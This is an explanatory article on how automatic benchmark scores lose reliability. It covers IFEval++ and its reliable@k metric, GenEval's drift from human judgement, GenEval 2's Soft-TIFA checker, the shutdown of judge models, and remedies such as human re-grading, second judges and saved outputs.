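*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) tested smaller changes. For each of the 541 program-checked instructions in IFEval, a language model wrote nine variants, which the paper calls "cousin prompts". Each instruction has three variants of each type below.

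| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post of at least 400 words about the best way to get a good night's sleep |
| Rephrasing | The same request and word limit in different words |
| Distractor | The original, plus a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The same request, but with "around 450 words" |

When a prompt includes a distractor, the checking program tests only the original requirements. For a reconfigured prompt, it uses the new word limit. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the checking code and had it look for invalid variants. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, GPT-5 mini caught all but three.

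The resulting benchmark, IFEval++, has ten versions of each instruction, including the original. Its score, *reliable@k*, gives credit only if the model passes all *k* versions. Let *p*ⱼ be 1 if the model passes version *j* and 0 if it fails. For one instruction:

reliable@*k* = 1 if *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ = *k*, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark averages this over all 541 instructions. The calculation is the same as for the all-met score, but it combines versions of an instruction instead of the requirements within a single instruction.

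A model that passes 90% of individual prompts can have almost any score on this measure. For example, it might answer ten versions of each of 100 instructions and fail 100 of the 1,000 prompts.

| How the failures fall | Accuracy on single prompts | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|
| It fails every version of ten instructions | 90% | 90% |
| Failures are independent | 90% | 35% |
| It fails one version of every instruction | 90% | 0% |

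Real models fall between the first two cases. Two models with accuracies of 90.4% and 90.6% on the original prompts had reliable@10 scores of 66.4% and 63.4%. For more than a third of the instructions, therefore, each model failed at least one version.

Across the 46 models, reliable@10 was 18.3% to 61.8% lower than ordinary accuracy in relative terms. The table shows the most reliable model, one of the two models above, and the model with the largest drop. The middle columns combine the original with three variants of one type.

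| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Open model with 90.6% accuracy | 90.6% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The rephrasings are the clearest test of wording because they keep the same request and requirements. They lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points, much less than the 17.5-point drop for all ten versions together. The larger drop measures more than sensitivity to wording, because a distractor adds a requirement and a reconfiguration can make an instruction harder. For example, "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400".

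Some drop is also inevitable, because a model can't pass all ten versions more often than it passes the original. But Dong and colleagues normally had each model choose its most likely next token every time, so random variation between attempts is an unlikely cause. In an earlier trial with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

A few faulty variants could lower the scores noticeably. If 1% of the variants were invalid and their faults were independent, about 9% of the instructions would have at least one invalid variant, and even a perfect model would score about 91%.

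Rankings by reliability can differ from rankings by accuracy. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on ordinary accuracy but seventh on reliable@10. However, its reliable@10 score of 61.6% was only 0.4 points above the next model's, and the margin of error with 541 instructions is about 4 points, so its exact rank is uncertain.

Dong and colleagues found that generating several answers and rejecting unsuitable ones was the most effective remedy. With this method, the small model Qwen3-4B became more reliable than a single attempt by Llama 3.3 70B, which had been the best open model at 71.0%.

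## Why do benchmark scores lose their meaning over time?

A benchmark's instructions and checker often stay the same for years while the models change. *Benchmark drift* is the growing disagreement between the automatic score and human judgement as this happens. The best-documented case is GenEval, a test of image generators, because researchers compared its results with human judgements in 2023 and again in 2025.

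### How GenEval checks an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, wanted an automatic test that would show which part of a prompt an image had missed. Their 553 short prompts ask for one object, two objects, a number of objects from two to four, a colour, a relative position, or two objects in different colours. For "a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog", the check works like this:

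1. An object detector called Mask2Former looks for a racket and a dog, and outlines each one it finds.
2. A program replaces everything outside each outline with grey.
3. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, picks the likeliest colour for each object.
4. The image passes only if both objects are there and have the right colours.

For numbers, the program counts the detected objects. For positions, it compares the centres of the boxes around them.

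On 1,200 images, GenEval's judgments matched people's 83% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 88% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues already knew of some weaknesses. The outline of an object with holes can include the background behind it, which causes errors in the colour check. The detector can also count overlapping objects of the same kind as one, and it is less accurate on clip art because it was trained on photographs.

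### How far did GenEval move from human judgement?

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of images from eight systems. The table shows seven of these systems, from the oldest, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| System | GenEval's score | People's score | Expected score with the 2023 error rate |
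|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 65% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 78% |

GenEval's score for Gemini was 17.7 points too low, an error much larger than the 2 or 3 point improvements developers often report. Gemini also scored below Bagel on GenEval, although people rated Gemini 5 points higher.

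Kamath and colleagues explain the growing gap by the change in the images, which no longer resemble those that the detector and CLIP can handle. But much of the gap would have appeared even if the checker had become no less accurate. In 2023, it disagreed with people on 17% of images. Suppose it still makes that many errors, equally often on good and bad images, and a share *t* of a system's images are right:

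GenEval's score = 0.83 × *t* + 0.17 × (1 − *t*)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the checker would wrongly fail about 7% of all images and wrongly pass about 10%, so the errors nearly cancel out. For Gemini, it would wrongly fail about 16% and wrongly pass only 1%, because Gemini produces so few bad images. The same checker therefore comes to underestimate a system's score as the system improves.

This calculation comes within 4 points of GenEval's actual score for all eight systems. A growing gap in the scores is therefore weak evidence that the detector has become less accurate. The calculation doesn't show that the error rate stayed the same, however, since errors on good and bad images may have changed in different ways.

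### The EPIC audit

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that generates an image, checks each requirement with several vision tools, and then edits the image or starts again if something is wrong. The method scored 90.0% on GenEval, with 227 failed images. When the researchers checked those images with GPT-5.5, it classified 190 of them (83.7%) as doing what the prompt asked.

| Type of prompt | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
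|---|---|---|
| Two objects in different colours | 90 | 75 |
| One colour | 41 | 29 |
| Number of objects | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| One object | 3 | 3 |

GenEval detected no carrot in an image for "a blue carrot" and no stop sign in an image that was supposed to include a yellow one. Its detector was trained on photographs, which probably included few blue carrots or yellow stop signs. GenEval also rejected a tennis racket that it classified as brown, but GPT-5.5 classified the racket as green and accepted it.

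If GPT-5.5 was right every time and GenEval passed no bad images, EPIC's true score would be about 98%. Neither condition is certain. GPT-5.5 is a judge model too, and a lenient judge would also have accepted many of these images. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many bad images GenEval passed. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that 83.7% isn't the detector's error rate on correct images. That share is also probably unusually high for EPIC, because its own checks had already removed many real mistakes.

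The researchers audited only their own method's images. Two rival methods scored above 96% with the same detector, and the audit can't show why the detector gave EPIC lower scores.

### What does GenEval 2 change?

Kamath and colleagues replaced both GenEval's prompts and its checker. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, built from templates with 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), 9 relations, and numbers from two to seven. Half of the objects are not in COCO, the photo collection that supplied all of GenEval's objects. Each prompt has three to ten "atoms", which are single objects, attributes, numbers or relations; "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five.

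The new checker, Soft-TIFA, uses a template to write one question for each atom. An open vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the image, and the score for each question is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose an image shows four pigs instead of three, and the probabilities are:

| Pigs | Pink | Three | Jumping over | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

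Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, here 0.82, to estimate how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean, here 0.76, to estimate how many whole prompts are right. But a person would fail this image, so the geometric mean overestimates the all-met score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean was 44.6%, while people found everything right in only 31.0% of the images. This 13.6-point gap is nearly as large as the error in the old benchmark, but in the opposite direction.

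Soft-TIFA is better than VQAScore at telling correct images from incorrect ones. If we pick one of each at random, Soft-TIFA gives the correct image the higher score 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which is computed by asking the same vision model a single question about the whole prompt.

Qwen-Image scored highest in the human ratings, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, after a language model had first added detail to each prompt. These systems are from 2025, and OpenAI alone has since released several newer ones, including GPT-Image-2.6 in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

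Among 2026 systems, the small open model FLUX.2-Klein-9B scores a geometric mean of 34.2% in a single attempt, and EPIC raises this to 71.5% with an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt. With EPIC, the score still falls from 89% for prompts with three atoms to 48% for those with ten. EPIC scores lowest on verbs such as "chasing", at 41.6%, but some of those failures may be judging errors, because Kamath and colleagues found that vision models are stricter than people about verbs.

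The improvement may also be less obvious to people than the judge's scores suggest. On DrawBench, another set of 200 prompts, a requirement-by-requirement score similar to Soft-TIFA rose from 65.3 to 77.6 with EPIC. But when volunteers compared how well the images followed the prompt, EPIC won 54% of comparisons against a single attempt, with ties counted as half, and that lead wasn't statistically significant.

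### When the judge disappears

The model used to judge a benchmark can also become unavailable. Several text benchmarks specified particular versions of GPT-4 as the judge so that everyone's scores would be comparable. Two of these versions, from March and November 2023, shut down on 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) couldn't use the original judges for ComplexBench, InFoBench and FollowBench, so it used GPT-5.4 mini for all three. It could still use the original judge for CFBench, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 October, along with o3-mini, the judge in AdvancedIF. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

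Zheng and colleagues scored all their models with the same new judge, so the models' scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with scores from older papers. Their untrained Qwen3-4B scores 70.6% on ComplexBench, and GPT-4 scored 80.0% in the original paper. But the first figure is an all-met score and the second is a requirement-level score, and different judges produced them.

The effect of a new judge on scores varies. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents, describes a project whose judge, Gemini 3 Pro, became unavailable between March and July. Its successor scored the same saved outputs at 77.3% instead of 80.4%, partly because it checked that files existed instead of relying on the agent's claim. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, using a second judge changed the models' overall scores by at most 1.7 points and left the ranking unchanged.

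Replacing the judge can shift some models' scores more than others, so researchers can't always correct for the change by adding the same number of points to every score. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, a second judge raised scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. That difference could reverse a 5-point lead. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate users' needs, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when the judge was Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6.

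Even a small update can make a judge model useless for a task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was somewhat more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a different and specific explanation for each one. The average score wouldn't have revealed this problem. The same version worked normally on code reviews, so a judge needs a new check for each kind of task.

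### Drift, saturation and contamination

Even with a perfect checker, a benchmark can become less informative through saturation or contamination. *Saturation* means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between systems. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test items.

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
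| Drift | Too high or too low, depending on the checker's errors | Have people grade recent outputs |
| Saturation | Nearly the same for all good systems | See whether human-graded scores are near 100% |
| Contamination | Higher than the model would get on new items | Test on new items of similar difficulty |

GenEval had both drift and saturation, and the drift hid the saturation. With expanded prompts, GenEval scored the four newest systems between 79.6% and 87.2%, while human raters scored them between 94.8% and 96.7%. Most of the apparent room for improvement was detector error, so a developer could gain several points by making objects easier to detect without making the images more correct. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open image generator, still includes GenEval scores, but only for comparison with older work.

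Human grading doesn't reveal contamination, because a memorised answer can be correct. Zheng and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing their test prompts with their training prompts, and found no exact matches after standardising capital letters and spacing. This check rules out direct copies, but it can't detect paraphrases or the problem suspected with IFEval, where models may have trained on the same types of requirement with different wording.

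### What do the remedies cost?

The most direct remedy is to compare the checker's judgments with people's again whenever models have changed a lot. This is expensive if three people judge every image, as in the GenEval study, but a sample can reveal large errors. With 200 of Gemini's images, the margin of error on the 17.7-point gap would have been about 6 points. A sample that small couldn't confirm a gap of 2 or 3 points.

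Researchers can avoid having to change judges by using an open model and keeping a copy, as Kamath and colleagues recommend. This costs little beyond the hardware to run the model. But even an unchanged judge can become less accurate as new image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's vision model as judges and found that VQAScore was less accurate on images from systems released after the judge. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because its questions about single objects are easier. Newer images may also be harder to judge, as better text outputs are.

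A second judge is an easy way to check the first. Li and colleagues had an unrelated open model answer the same GenEval 2 questions as the official judge. If a new method scores higher only with the official judge, it may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. Agreement between the two judges is reassuring, but both can make the same mistakes.

Developers can also train a specialised judge. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trained small open judges on 250,000 examples from a much larger vision model, without any human ratings. This saves money on annotation, but the researchers still need human ratings to find out how good the judges are.

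Hidden or newly written items protect against contamination, but not against drift. If the items are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, and testing a commercial model still sends them to the company that runs it. New items, such as the questions *JFinBench* takes from the latest certification exams, avoid these problems. However, one year's exam may be harder than the last, so some models have to take both to make scores comparable across years. GenEval 2's templates could produce new prompts with almost no effort, though a model that had trained on the templates would still have an advantage.

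Publishing outputs along with scores lets researchers judge the outputs again later. *OneDayAgent* could measure the effect of its new judge only because it had kept the outputs from March. Storage is cheap for text and manageable for images and speech, but outputs may contain private or copyrighted material, and new verdicts cost money. A full rescoring isn't always necessary. Zhang and Yang propose giving the new judge about 200 test calls first. If the judge only shifts the scale, researchers can adjust the old scores. If it changes the order, they have to score everything again, and if it gives almost everything the same score, they shouldn't use it.

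Saved outputs will matter even more once the tested systems are no longer available. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o-mini-TTS, which many of the speech studies tested, on 6 January 2027. After that, researchers who want to compare a new speech system with it under a better judge will need saved recordings of its output.
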